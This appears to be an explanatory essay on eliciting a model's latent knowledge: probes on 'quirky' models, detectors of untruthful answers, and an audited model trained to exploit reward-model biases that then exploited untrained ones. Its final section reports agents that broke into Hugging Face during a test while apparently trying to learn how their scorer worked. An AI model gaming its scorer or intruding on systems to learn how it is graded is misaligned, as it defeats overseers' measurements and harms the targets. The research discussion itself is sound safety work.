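A model might have to work out the right answer to reproduce Bob's errors. To accept 69, it has to compute the correct sum, 59, much as a network that predicts the scores of gullible chess raters may have to find the refutation they would miss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the most successful method recovered 92% of the gap for both hemispheres and reviews, where Bob's rules don't require the right answer, compared with 81% for addition. For hemispheres, a model can apply Bob's longitude rule without using the city's latitude.

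### Where the probe looks

Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, whichever name was in the prompt, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead and so reported Bob's wrong answers. We might expect this if the network first computes several things about the question and only later selects what to write.

Someone who can't check the difficult answers needs a way to choose the layer in advance. Mallen and colleagues tested the probe on questions like those it had trained on, and chose the earliest layer where its lead over guessing was at least 95% of its lead in the best layer. This method requires no answers to Bob's questions, but it is a rule of thumb. A probe that performs perfectly on Alice's questions may still read the model's output on Bob's.

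Mallen and colleagues also tried two methods that search for the truth without labels, by looking for a property on which a statement and its negation disagree. These methods rarely switched to following the output, and each recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions. But they recovered only 15% and 36% when they learned from all the examples, as a method without labels is supposed to do. Developers who hope to avoid raters' mistakes by using no labels might therefore still need to find a set of questions that the model answers truthfully.

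Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had stopped answering truthfully, without determining the correct answers. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. The best version of this detector separated Bob's difficult questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It must have been responding partly to the change in the answers, and not only to the change of name, because it did worst on questions where the model had hardly learned Bob's errors and was almost perfect on nearly all the others.

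### What the quirky models leave open

Results from the quirky models support Wentworth's distinction between holding a concept and acting on it. With Alice in the prompt, the correct answer determined what the model wrote. Replacing Alice with Bob made the model write something else, even though a probe could still read the correct answer.

But Mallen and colleagues trained the models on Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's errors, so tracking the truth helped them in training. A model trained on human ratings may never be rewarded for the true answer to a question that all its raters get wrong. The students that Burns and colleagues trained only on a weak teacher's labels come closer to that situation. Probes could still recover the correct answers from them, so models don't seem to need labels as reliable as Alice's to keep representing the truth. Those students had learned the relevant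 facts in pretraining, though, and their training on the weak labels was short.

The kind of training also had some effect. Mallen and colleagues usually trained only a small number of weights added to each model. When they trained all the weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap in the harder test, down from 76% for the same group of models. Heavier training might reduce this further. But the probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models, which is encouraging for using them on future systems.

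A probe also can't show that the model used the truth when it answered as Bob. In some cases, though, information clearly affects a model's behaviour even if the model never states it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. Neither the prompt nor the training data contained the word, but the researchers were able to infer it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. The hidden word was steering the output, because the model couldn't have given good hints without it.

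More recent work tries to have the model report such knowledge itself. Instead of a separate probe, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, which can draw on the same internal states. If this works, people could ask about an answer in ordinary language. They would still need to know whether the second persona was reporting the truth or what they would like to hear, which is the same problem as telling a direct translator from a human simulator.

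### A model that aims at its scorer

Bob's answers came from fixed rules, and the models did not need to represent a rater who liked them. Wentworth expects a model that would pursue high ratings in whatever way works. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model of roughly this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught it about several biases in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit.

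Suppose a language model is trained on documents stating that reward models give higher scores to answers with proverbs and to answers with footnotes, and is then rewarded only for adding proverbs. If it learns just the habit of adding proverbs, there is no reason for it to add footnotes too, because the two features have nothing in common except that reward models score both highly. If it does begin to add footnotes, it has probably learned something like "add what reward models score highly" and is using the documents to determine which features those are.

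The model can therefore use "what the scorer likes" as a concept that links facts about the scorer to its own behaviour, including behaviour that training never rewarded. This is better evidence that the model aims for a high score than the persuasive answers that Wen, Zhong and colleagues found after RLHF, because a model could learn those as separate habits. It doesn't show that the model worked out a plan for getting a high score, though, since the model might only have picked up a general tendency to write in the ways its training documents described. One way to check would be to teach the model that the scorer now favours different features and see whether its answers change to match.

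The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers deliberately created both necessary conditions. They told the model what scorers like and rewarded it for acting on that. Developers don't deliberately do either, so an ordinary model has to pick up beliefs about scorers from scattered text or from its own training. Most of what earns it a high score is also good work, so training often does little to favour pleasing the scorer over being helpful.

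Still, neither ingredient is unusual. Research papers describe the biases of reward models in detail, and those papers may end up in the pretraining data of later models. Training against a biased reward model then rewards answers that exploit its biases, even if nobody intended that. Ordinary training could therefore lead a model from knowing about a scorer to aiming at it, but how many models do this is an open question.

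Models outside such experiments also appear to have tried to find out how they are scored. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. That scorer was not a human rater, and an agent can look for weaknesses in an automatic scorer without having any concept of what people approve of. The incident is therefore better evidence that models act on information about their grading than that they try to please raters.
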